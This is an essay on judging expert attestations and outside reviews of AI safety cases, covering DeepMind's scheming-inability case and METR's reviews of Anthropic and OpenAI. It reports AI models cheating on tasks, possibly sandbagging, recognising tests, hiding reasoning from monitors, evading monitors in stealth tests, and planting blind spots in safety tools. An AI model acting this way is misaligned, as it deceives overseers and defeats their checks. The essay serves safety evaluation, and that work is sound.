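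The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, makes the same argument about a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them. Their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own word, because they would agree with him whether he was right or wrong. But a follower who sometimes checks the guru's claims, and is more likely to reject the false ones, does add some evidence, so Goldman does not require complete independence.

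The three people who signed the Model M statement all relied on the same 60 tasks and the same graders, so a reader should count their signatures as little more than one. A vice-president who signed after reading only their summary would add accountability but hardly any evidence. A manager who had tried to give Model M a junior researcher's duties for a month would add much more evidence, even without any expertise in testing.

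The reader's evidence can also overlap with the experts'. If the reader's 80% already reflects the scores of 11 and 16, a sign-off that only summarises those scores should not raise it again. The sign-off then adds only what the experts know beyond the published details, such as how the model behaves in daily work. So an expert's word should count for more with a reader who has seen only a general assurance, but that reader is also less able to judge how reliable the expert is.

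### Confirmation measures

Bloomfield and Rushby note in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) that a reader can be highly confident in a claim even if the evidence does little to justify it. Someone already 99% sure that Model M was below the threshold would be 99.4% sure after the weak sign-off. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend confirmation measures, which assess how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. The table gives four of them for the two sign-offs above, starting from 80% confidence and using base-10 logarithms. C is the claim and E is the evidence.

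| Measure | Formula | Experts pass 60% of capable models | Experts pass 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keynes | log [P(C given E) ÷ P(C)] | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Eells | P(C given E) − P(C) | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Good | log [P(E given C) ÷ P(E given not C)] | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| Kemeny and Oppenheim | [P(E given C) − P(E given not C)] ÷ [P(E given C) + P(E given not C)] | 0.23 | 0.81 |

All four measures are zero if the evidence is irrelevant. Good's measure, which comes from his wartime codebreaking work with Alan Turing, is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Unlike the measures of Keynes and Eells, it does not depend on how confident the reader was before seeing the evidence.

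The measures can rank the same evidence differently. Suppose one report raises a reader's confidence from 50% to 80%, and another raises it from 90% to 99%. The first report scores higher on Eells's measure because it added 30 percentage points, while the second added nine. The second scores higher on Good's measure because its likelihood ratio is 11, compared with four for the first. Good's ranking is usually more useful for a safety decision, because the second report cut the chance of being wrong from one in ten to one in a hundred.

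Bloomfield and Rushby also derive a formula for how much a second piece of evidence, E₂, adds to the first, E₁:

> P(C | E₁ and E₂) ÷ P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) ÷ P(E₂ | E₁)

The right-hand side is largest when E₂ would be surprising given E₁ alone but expected if the claim is also true. If a program has passed many tests, we expect it to pass another of the same kind. A good result from an analysis of its code adds more because the analysis could still have gone badly. In the Model M example, a second independent sign-off multiplies the reader's confidence by 1.05, while one based on the same report as the first multiplies it by about 1.003.

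One objection is that people have to make up the inputs, and sceptics point to experiments in which people handle probabilities badly. In one, 1% of the population has a disease, and a test detects every case but gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has about a 9% chance of being ill, but the average answer is 85%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that a positive result does strongly support the claim that the person is ill, and that people may be reporting the strength of that support, which they judge quite well by instinct, rather than the probability of illness.

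This may explain the experiment, but the answer of 85% is still wrong for any decision that depends on the chance of illness. A board that hears of a favourable sign-off and feels nearly certain could make the same mistake about a dangerous model. Bloomfield and Rushby do want assessors to apply the rules of probability in cases like this. The reply also gives no help in finding the right inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer estimates, in numbers or in words such as "low" and "high", but require only that assessors explain in writing how far the evidence supports the claim or separates it from the alternatives. They also think that estimating several measures is useful because each makes assessors consider the evidence from a different angle, and because conflicting estimates reveal a mistake.

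Many safety engineers remain unconvinced by methods that express confidence as a number. Barrett and colleagues cite a study by Graydon and Holloway, who found that some of these methods gave implausible results, and that their supporters had usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them. Of the 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one positively. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case also declined to publish numbers, because the inputs were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

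In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend their earlier methods of combining confidence for general use. Those methods multiplied the confidence in each part of an argument or added up the doubts. Under both, an extra line of support lowered confidence in the conclusion, because it was one more thing that could be false. Barrett and colleagues' figure of 99.3% confidence for each of seven parts came from these methods. It is right for seven independent claims that must all be true, but not for an argument in which several lines of evidence support the same claim. Bloomfield and Rushby's new method treats these two cases differently. Its inputs are still subjective judgements, and assessors use it only after checking the argument's logic and searching for defeaters.

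Bloomfield and Rushby give historical examples of problems with both verbal and numerical estimates. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too optimistic, although engineers had serious concerns about how the shuttle's seals would perform in the cold.

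A reader can avoid both mistakes by trying a range of inputs. If the experts might pass anywhere from 10% to 60% of models that are too capable, the reader's confidence in Model M should be between 86% and 97%. If the company would make the same decision at both figures, nobody needs a more precise one. If it would release at 97% but not at 86%, it should try to find out how often its experts pass models they should fail before it relies on their signatures.

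### When a layperson may defer

Most people who rely on a safety attestation cannot judge the evidence themselves, so they need ways to judge the experts. Goldman considers a layperson who has to choose between two experts who disagree. He argues that the layperson's trust need not be blind, and describes five kinds of evidence the layperson can use.

The first is the experts' arguments. A layperson may not understand the technical claims but can see whether each expert answers the other's objections. If a critic says the 60 tasks leave out most of what a junior researcher does in a week, and the head of testing replies only that the team is highly experienced, a layperson can notice that the reply doesn't answer the objection. However, a fluent speaker may seem to win an exchange without being right.

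The second is agreement from other experts, which counts only to the extent that those experts are independent. The third is how qualified judges rate the experts, including by awarding degrees and accreditation. This is of limited use in AI safety because no established body accredits people to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The fourth is the experts' interests and biases. Goldman warns that a bias shared by a whole community is harder to detect than one person's financial interest, because it makes the community's agreement less informative. For Model M, a reader should ask whether the signers would gain from its release and whether everyone the company consulted has the same view of what research involves.

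The fifth source of evidence is the experts' track record, which Goldman thinks may be the best. A layperson cannot follow the calculations behind a predicted eclipse but can see whether the sky goes dark at the stated time. AI experts also make predictions that anyone can check later, such as when a model will reach a given score. But no single event settles whether they were right that a model's safeguards were strong enough.

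One reply to Goldman is that people need expertise to use his tests properly. Suppose an expert correctly predicted the last ten benchmark results. Laypeople still have to decide whether that skill carries over to detecting a model that hides its abilities, which is itself a technical question. They face the same problem when they judge whether a rebuttal was good or a qualification relevant. The problem is less serious for conflicts of interest, since anyone can understand that a signer owns shares in the company. Goldman's tests are therefore better at ruling out some experts than at choosing between two who seem honest and competent.

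The philosopher Moti Mizrahi is more sceptical, arguing in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that under uncertainty, experts' judgements are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that experts have much the same biases. If so, an expert's status alone is not a good reason to believe them. The record on AI only partly supports this. AI experts did better than superforecasters on the benchmark questions in the 2022 tournament, but not well enough to justify trusting a forecast just because an expert made it.

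How much care a layperson needs also depends on the kind of expertise. *Psychological insights for judging expertise and implications for adversarial legal contexts* distinguishes "show-it" from "know-it" performances, which differ in how visible, measurable and immediate they are. The perfume tester's skill is a "show-it" performance, while a judgement that a model is safe is closer to "know-it". Others therefore need to check both that the safety expert's method works in general and that the expert applied it properly.

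A layperson can therefore reasonably defer to experts on a narrow claim when the experts have been right about similar claims and at least one of them has no stake in the answer. For example, a layperson could defer to the graders on whether a piece of research was acceptable, especially if a second set of graders agreed. There is much less reason to defer to the head of testing on whether Model M is hiding an ability, because few people have a track record on that question.

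### The Personal Understanding Statement

An executive who decides whether to release a model has to rely on experts too, but must also answer for the decision. The 2026 proposal by Barrett and colleagues that decision-makers write a small assurance case about their own understanding includes rules for relying on others. They call the document a Personal Understanding Statement. For each part of it, the decision-maker has to say which of two kinds of understanding they have:

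- **Direct grasp** means that they can reconstruct, explain and defend that part of the argument themselves.
- **Warranted deference** means that they cannot reconstruct it, but they know what role it plays and have good reasons to trust the people who produced it. They must state those reasons.

How the decision is framed can undermine the other three things the statement covers, which are the safety argument, the system in its setting and the decision itself. An executive might fully understand whether Model M is safe enough to release in September but never have asked whether releasing it to a few customers would bring most of the benefit.

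The decision-maker shows their grasp of each of the four through five capabilities. For the safety argument, they should be able to:

- **reason** about why the main claims follow from the evidence;
- **explain** the argument in their own words to someone who challenges it;
- **predict** how it would change if, for example, one test turned out to be unreliable;
- **challenge** it by finding plausible defeaters and simplifications that carry too much weight;
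- **revise** it, by saying what would have to change for it to support the decision, and whether that is feasible.

The decision-maker also keeps a register of what they do not understand. Each entry records how well they grasp the item and whether the decision depends on it. If the decision does not depend on it, they can simply note the gap. If it does, they must learn more, defer to someone with stated reasons, or not decide. The researchers tried the method on their fictional robotics company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. Its register included these entries:

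| Item | Grasp | Does the decision depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal architecture of the AI model | Its role only | No |
| Claimed performance of the oversight controls | Its role only | Yes |
| How the team derived its one-in-10,000 risk target | Not at all | Yes |
| Whether a recall of faulty code already in products would work | Partial | Not for further investment, but yes for deployment |

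The top claim in RobotCorp's safety case included a risk target. According to a separate list of defeaters, nobody had derived the figure. A reader who saw only the finished case might have taken it for the result of a calculation.

Four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy ran the trial over 12 weeks, supported by a team leader and the method's developer. They played both the experts who wrote the safety analysis and the decision-maker who relied on it. They first considered whether RobotCorp could rely on DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5, the model behind the coding agent, and found several problems. The safety case covered only use inside Google, under Google's own oversight, which a customer does not get when it buys the model. The reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm was also 100 times RobotCorp's limit of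 $10 million. DeepMind's experts could therefore be right about their own claim without showing that the agent was safe enough for RobotCorp.

The team then added safety controls and changed the decision. RobotCorp would now decide whether to invest in developing the controls and gathering evidence for a later deployment decision, rather than whether to deploy the agent.

The team also devised tests of the decision-maker's understanding. In one, the decision-maker explains the oversight argument to a colleague, and passes if the colleague can restate it without further help. In another, an expert plants errors in a plausible analysis and the decision-maker must find them. In a third, the decision-maker predicts the effects of six changes that an expert has kept secret, and needs at least five correct or well-reasoned answers to pass.

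The trial showed that people can write such a statement and design tests for it. Because nobody took the tests, it did not show that they can distinguish someone who understands a safety case from someone who has only read it carefully. Writing the statements did make team members acknowledge gaps in their understanding, even though they had worked on the analysis themselves. One wrote that the apparent completeness of the oversight argument made them wary, because a well-built argument can make people feel they understand it before they do.

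Some of the proposed marking is weak. The decision-maker would mark several answers, and the project group would mark others by consensus, but the group could have the same blind spots. The register for the choice of framing contained no entries. The person responsible may have understood that choice fully or may not have looked hard enough, and only the tests could help to tell which.

Barrett and colleagues leave open how to justify deference in a large organisation. A chief executive might defer to a chief technology officer, who defers to the head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. If the first three each sign because the level below did, the four levels of approval rest only on the engineers' evidence, as with Goldman's guru and his followers.

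For Model M, the chief executive might understand only what the check for hidden ability is for, even though the decision depends on it. "The head of testing approved it" would be a poor reason to defer. A better reason would be that another team had trained several models to hide an ability, the check had exposed most of them, and someone outside the testing team had confirmed the results.

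## How outsiders test a safety argument

An executive who relies on the head of testing has good reason to want an outside check of the work. In April 2026, six outside reviewers published a review of Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. They worked almost entirely from what DeepMind had published. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments with much more help, including unredacted drafts and answers from Anthropic's staff.

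### DeepMind's argument

Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind set out the safety case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). In outline, it runs:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned AI needs both basic situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

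DeepMind's conclusion follows from its premises. If harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, lacking either is enough to prevent it, so DeepMind did not have to show that the model lacked both. The safety case has a branch for each premise. To support the premise that harm requires both abilities, DeepMind cited other researchers and its own account of how a model might sabotage code, sabotage research or mislead decision-makers. To assess whether the model had them, it ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and compared the model's stealth with that of a few humans.

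*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes the argument as unusually open about its structure, its dependence on tests and some of its own weaknesses. A vaguer document would have given the reviewers fewer premises to challenge, so the number of objections they raised is a poor guide to how DeepMind compares with other developers.

### What the claim covered

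Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and listed their doubts, so that the group would not settle on one person's objections. Many of the problems reported in the final review were already on these lists. Reviewers with more experience in AI and safety engineering found more of them while reading alone.

The team then compared the rest of the paper with the top claim in DeepMind's diagram, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Read literally, that claim also covers a misaligned model that does damage openly, but the text was mostly about harm through scheming. In the abstract, the models were "almost certainly incapable" of such harm, which is weaker than "could not".

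The reviewers understood that DeepMind had worded the claim broadly on purpose, because it assumed that human oversight would stop severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If so, the safety case depends on how well the oversight works as well as on what the model is unable to do, but DeepMind had presented it as an inability argument and had tested only the model.

They also needed to know what system the claim was about. DeepMind had not described one in enough detail, so they drew their own, with eleven components. These included the people who set tasks and approve results, the software that assembles the model's prompts, its memory, its tools and the monitors that watch it. DeepMind's tests covered only one of these components, the language model.

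The system's other components can supply abilities that the model lacks. A prompt may state where the model is running, so the model does not have to work this out. Its memory may collect facts about the company over many sessions. The software around it may combine small actions that each look harmless to a monitor. A model could therefore fail every test of stealth and situational awareness and still have some of both once the company deploys it.

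Next, the reviewers looked for routes to severe harm without relying on DeepMind's threat model. In one route, a misaligned model that helps write safety tools adds a search pattern that skips certain files. The change is small enough to pass review, and months later a more capable successor exploits the blind spot. The reviewers thought this route had low to moderate plausibility but would become more likely as AI writes more of the code.

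In another scenario, a security engineer in a hurry gives an AI tool broad access to find and fix vulnerabilities. Its patch passes the tests but contains a weakness that outside attackers later discover. The reviewers thought this moderately plausible, and it doesn't require stealth, situational awareness or even misalignment. DeepMind could fairly reply that its paper was about scheming, not honest mistakes, but that reply defends only the narrower claim in the text.

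### "Expert consensus" and "threat modelling and examples"

The safety argument relies most heavily on expert judgement for its premise that harm requires both abilities. DeepMind's diagram labelled the evidence for one half of this premise "expert consensus" and for the other half "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers traced both labels to their sources.

DeepMind cited two works as evidence of a consensus that a misaligned AI needs at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. One, a 2022 report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, describes how a model might learn to deceive the people training it by reasoning about its situation. The reviewers agreed that the report supports the claim that deliberate scheming requires some situational awareness. But Cotra did not say how much a model needs or how to measure it.

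The other was a 2024 paper by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann. They argue that situational awareness helps a model deceive its developers, but they also discuss failures that don't require it. A model may exploit flaws in how its trainers score it (reward hacking), or learn a goal that matched the intended one only during training (goal misgeneralisation). DeepMind cited the paper on situational awareness and deception but left out these other failures.

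DeepMind cited three more papers on how much situational awareness is dangerous. Two mainly measure situational awareness and find that it seems to grow with model size, but they don't identify the level at which it becomes dangerous. The third, by an earlier DeepMind team, connects a model's knowledge of itself to its ability to act on that knowledge, which is closer to what the safety case needed. The reviewers judged that all this literature supports, at most, the claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

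"Consensus" was DeepMind's own summary of a small literature, since none of these sources is a survey of experts. The label makes the premise look like the result of an expert elicitation, but no panel was asked a question, so there was no range of answers to report. A reader who trusted the label would have had no reason to check the papers.

The evidence cited as "Threat modelling and examples" was even less substantial. It was meant to support the claim that humans under a company's ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind inferred from this claim that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company. They found no formal threat model, worked example, case study or data.

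They broke this analogy into three assumptions: that ordinary oversight has prevented severe harm by insiders, that companies will supervise AI at least as closely as they supervise staff, and that AI resembles humans in the ways that matter for supervision. DeepMind itself had listed reasons to doubt the last two: AI may act much faster than people, reviewers may face far more AI-written code than they can check, and a company may save money by supervising less.

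The reviewers challenged the first assumption by citing the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital accidents. In each, a single faulty change got past ordinary controls. The CrowdStrike update cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. Knight Capital is a weaker example because its loss was below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers had set for a severe loss.

Both cases were also accidents, while the safety case was about a model acting deliberately. This difference matters less than it seems, because sabotage that looks like an honest mistake can get past any controls that the mistake can. The saboteur then needs access more than skill at hiding. The counterexamples are strongest for harm that is over before anyone can react, as it was at Knight. A model that needed months to take control of a company's computers would have to stay hidden for much longer, and DeepMind's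 premise may well be right about that kind of harm.

### Doubts that DeepMind had already listed

Two reviewers checked the logic of every step in the argument, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. They published a list of 20 defeaters, 10 of which, according to their notes, DeepMind had already identified. These included the possibilities that the tests were too hard or too specific to provide much evidence about real sabotage, and that the model was sandbagging.

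DeepMind's mistake with those ten was to write that the safety case would hold in the near future despite them, without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why it was acceptable. Readers therefore cannot tell whether DeepMind's experts had thought hard about sandbagging and judged it unlikely, or had mentioned it without considering it further.

The ten new defeaters mostly concern the boundary between the model and its surroundings. Two would change the structure of the argument. A model with stealth but no situational awareness might find what it needs in its prompt, and one with situational awareness but little stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. The reviewers therefore recommended that DeepMind show that the model lacks both stealth and situational awareness. This would strengthen the argument, but it still would not cover harm that requires neither ability.

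### How much the tests showed

The two reviewers who weighed the test results gave their ratings in words, from strong confirmation down to disconfirmation:

| Step in the argument | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests measure the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| Gemini did badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| Gemini lacks the ability | Weak | Weak |

The stealth column shows how moderate support for the early steps of an argument can leave weaker support for its conclusion. The conclusion holds only if both earlier steps are right and the test results also apply in real use, where the tools and monitors are different.

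Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness required the model to realise that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. A model might also fail to edit the file because it gives up easily or handles tools badly, so failure is not clear evidence that it lacks situational awareness. Each test took place in a single session and therefore did not measure anything a model might learn about its situation over weeks of use.

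The reviewers found two of the five stealth tests convincing. In one, the model had to notice a chance to misbehave, take it and remove the traces. In the other, it had to word forbidden content so that an automated monitor would miss it. A model with exceptional stealth should have done much better on both than Gemini did. Failure on a long strategy task was weaker evidence, because poor planning could equally explain it.

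DeepMind's argument required only one of the two abilities to be missing, so weak evidence about each would combine into a stronger case if errors in the two sets of tests were independent. But a model that was deliberately underperforming could have distorted both sets at once, and DeepMind had taken no measures to detect this.

The two reviewers could not directly use anything from the formal weighing. But one of the most useful findings in the review came from counting how many of the tests were really different, which required no probabilities.

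### The counter-cases

The reviewers developed their strongest objections into three counter-cases. They tried to show that DeepMind had not ruled out severe harm from Gemini, without arguing that Gemini would cause it. Showing this is enough to defeat the safety case if the developer carries the burden of proof.

The reviewers' case against the testing evidence has six parts, any one of which would be enough on its own. They objected that the tests were narrow and that the model might be sandbagging. They also objected that tests record only behaviour, so they cannot distinguish a model that lacks awareness from one that has it but does not act on it. Finally, they pointed out that engineers of safety-critical systems typically have to show failure rates of around one in a billion, and that no known method can demonstrate such a low rate by testing a system from the outside.

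Another counter-case is about the reliance on human oversight. DeepMind had not said who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or how they would shut it down. Many copies of one model may share a fault, unlike a workforce of different people. People who watch automated systems also tend to trust them too much and to tire of false alarms. The reviewers cited DeepMind's own results as support, in which models swayed human decisions between 35% and 56% of the time without detection.

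The remaining counter-case is about the company rather than the model. Test results for one version do not automatically apply to the next, so a developer needs strict control over changes. A model used inside the company might alter the software that tests it. Someone also needs the authority to stop a release despite commercial pressure. DeepMind's paper contained no evidence on these points, although the aviation, car and nuclear industries never treat product tests as sufficient on their own.

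Some of these objections would defeat any safety case that relies on testing a model whose workings nobody understands. A rejection from a reviewer who would reject every such case is as uninformative as a signature from an expert who signs everything. The finding about the configuration files is more informative because DeepMind could have avoided the problem with better tests. Reviewers would help decision-makers by separating the objections a developer could meet today from those that apply to the whole field.

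### How far to trust the review

The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, but DeepMind may not have meant it to support one. DeepMind cited the safety case in the information it published with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its later safety framework describes this approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind intended the safety case as research or as support for deployment. If it was a research paper, the missing hazard log and risk targets are not lapses, and the proper criticism is that nobody should have relied on it for a release.

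The reviewers also set out to show that the system was unsafe, following Leveson's advice on countering confirmation bias in people who write safety cases. This is useful in a reviewer, but it makes their verdict one side of an argument. One reviewer, Robin Bloomfield, helped devise the Assurance 2.0 method they applied, and several of the faults they list are departures from its notation. Some of the reviewers had not worked on safety cases before.

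The review does not include a reply from DeepMind, which would have helped readers weigh its findings. Without contact with DeepMind, the reviewers spent part of their four person-months reconstructing a system description and a list of hazards that the company may already have had. They say that regular contact would have let them reject the safety case early and ask for the missing material before going further.

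### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's review of an Anthropic report shows what changes when the developer answers questions. Anthropic released the pilot report on misalignment risk in October 2025 as practice for duties it might later have under its own policy. The report argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. According to the company's announcement, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic published an internal review and METR's review at the same time.

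METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. METR read the unredacted report and other internal material, and asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions. For example, Anthropic had to say whether it had trained the model to hide an ability, and whether METR knew of every tool that made the model more capable. These answers are attestations of fact, since METR could not have settled the questions by testing.

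METR's questions led Anthropic to correct one of its answers. Models like Claude write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read this text for signs of bad intentions. If a developer penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to hide the same reasoning. Anthropic first told METR that it had put a negligible amount of this pressure on the models. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

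METR's question led to the correction, but only Anthropic could look up the answer. To check other answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's responses. It had spoken to one by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not verify Anthropic's figures for how much computation went into the models.

METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main objection was that the model might reason about misaligned goals without writing the reasoning down, which Anthropic had considered too hard for the model. METR raised 6 significant and 17 minor issues in an earlier draft of its review, but only 3 significant and 9 minor ones in the published version, partly because Anthropic had changed its report in response.

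In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the same kind of argument about Claude Opus 4.6. METR again accepted the overall conclusion but was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests of its behaviour. METR said that the model could probably recognise many of the tests as artificial, and that Anthropic had not studied in depth how this affected the results.

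METR also knew that those tests had missed some bad behaviour, though nothing close to a secret plan. While measuring the model's abilities, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in exactly the same way.

Anthropic explained in private correspondence why the model had become more willing to help with safety research, and METR dropped its concern about the cause. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in an experiment that tested whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and said the true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

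Anthropic revised the report after seeing METR's draft, and METR removed two significant and six minor issues. One of these was that Anthropic had based its case on a single stage of training, although misaligned goals might also arise in other stages. The changes METR lists improved the report's wording and reasoning but did not make the model safer. METR also recommended changes beyond the report, including monitoring nearly all of the staff's use of Claude Code instead of 10%.

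METR was harsher about the section on automated research, where Anthropic relied on its survey of 16 staff. In May, METR (2026) published one review of the original section and another that took into account corrections it expected Anthropic to make. The original section had counted one respondent as answering no to the key question, though that person never answered it directly. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and to add that the survey had asked only about "modest" improvements to the model's tools.

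METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument, one that better survey questions would not have filled. Anthropic had argued that the model could not fully automate AI research. But even if humans still chose the direction of research, AI that did all the engineering and ran all the experiments might speed up progress enough to cause the dangers Anthropic was worried about.

METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because its own tests suggested the model was not capable enough and because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. In March, too, METR said it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. Anthropic could not have had the evidence from public use when it decided to release the model. METR's agreement is therefore good evidence that the risk was low, but little evidence of whether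 Anthropic's experts had enough grounds for saying so at the time.

### Faults that review finds and faults that it misses

Outside readers are good at finding faults in an argument. DeepMind's reviewers needed only the published paper and its sources to see that "expert consensus" meant two works, one of them cited selectively. METR could see from the survey questions how little the lowest available answer ruled out. Experts inside a company may overlook such faults because they already know what they meant.

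Faults in the facts behind an argument are much harder to find, and the developer usually has to find them itself. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters for dangerous requests. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that the company had not noticed the gap earlier and that the gap worsened the rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. METR had not reviewed the sections on those weapons in the previous report, but even a close reader of them might have seen only a correct description of how the filters were supposed to work.

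Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists other problems from the same disclosure. Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and had let agents with access to sensitive resources work unmonitored. It had also exposed models' written reasoning to grading pressure again. METR's checklist had led the company to find this kind of problem a year earlier, but a checklist cannot stop a problem from recurring.

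Reviewers who see internal data can also find where a public statement is weaker or stronger than the evidence behind it, which readers of the statement alone cannot do. In its August report, Anthropic said that AI was significantly speeding up its research, but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR compared the public report with the private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

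The comparison was part of an eleven-week investigation that METR published in November 2026. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, while humans remained in control of the research. METR had said that Anthropic's argument in May left out this kind of partial automation. The estimate does not directly contradict the company's statement in August, because it measures progress on benchmarks rather than the speed of research.

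A review can also come too late for the decision it concerns. METR's May review covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but Anthropic had issued its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the more capable Claude Mythos Preview a month earlier. DeepMind's safety case was nearly a year old when its reviewers published their review, and DeepMind had claimed only that the case would hold for immediate successors within four months.

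Even a timely review with full access would miss some faults. If a model can recognise tests and behave well in them, reviewers who run the same kinds of test as the developer will also be misled. Reviewers will also miss a danger that neither side has imagined, although this is less likely if each side lists hazards separately. A developer determined to deceive METR could probably have done so in the pilot, when a single interview was the main check on the developer's checklist answers.

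Finding a fault in a safety argument does not settle whether the model meets the threshold. DeepMind's reviewers showed that the argument for Gemini was inadequate but did not show that Gemini was dangerous, and METR three times accepted a conclusion while criticising the support for it. After the November investigation, however, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress (recorded in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). This was her own reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, rather than a finding by METR.

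Outsiders cannot easily check her reading, because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers speed up. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stands against its policy.

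## What reviewers can see, and how independent they are

Because of Anthropic's redactions, the public has to rely on METR's account of evidence that only METR has seen. METR had to rely on Anthropic for anything METR's staff could not look up themselves. Every outside review relies partly on statements by the developer that nobody else has checked. A review is stronger when it relies on few such statements and readers know what each statement is and who made it.

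### OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. An AI system read the reasoning GPT-5 wrote during the tests, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. But training pressure can lead a model to hide its reasoning, and a reviewer might not notice this from the text. METR therefore sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" that asked the company to confirm facts METR could not establish by testing.

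METR put a similar checklist to Anthropic, then asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the company's risk report or the documents behind it. A company can answer honestly and still be wrong, because it may not know about an employee who complained only to a regulator.

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the measured abilities and the monitoring results were "not misleading". The answers countered doubts about the evidence METR already had, rather than providing separate evidence that GPT-5 was weak. A false answer about training could therefore have undermined both the test scores and the reading of the model's reasoning.

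The public knows less about the answers than METR does. Lucas Sato of METR wrote on the forum LessWrong that METR had redacted details of the checklist and its specific language, but that none of the redactions affected its conclusions. The wording matters because an answer such as "We did not train the model to conceal its abilities" is stronger than "we are not aware of having done so", which could be true at a company where nobody had asked the training team. METR also attributes the answers to OpenAI as a whole. Readers could judge them better if they knew who had looked into each question and how.

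At a company where many teams work on the same model, a false answer probably comes from ignorance more often than from dishonesty. Lying about a specific question is risky, because colleagues who know the truth may later leave and reveal it. Anthropic's mistaken first answer about pressure on its models' reasoning seems to have come from ignorance, since the company corrected it after investigating. Reviewers therefore learn more by asking how a company checked than by asking for a firmer denial. If the company behind Model M says it did not train on the 60 test tasks, it should add that someone searched the training data for them, and describe the search.

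Reviewers can sometimes set up a test so that they don't have to rely on the developer's word. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes three Google DeepMind employees on a privately administered benchmark whose test prompts Google cannot see. Such a test removes the question of whether the company trained on the prompts.

At other times, people have to rely on the developer's word for something an outsider could have tested. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it said that it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards and that its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed the fix. AISI, the British government institute, could not properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. OpenAI had test results, but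 it reported them itself. AISI needed only the final version and enough time to check the fix, whereas a reviewer may have to ask a company how it trained a model.

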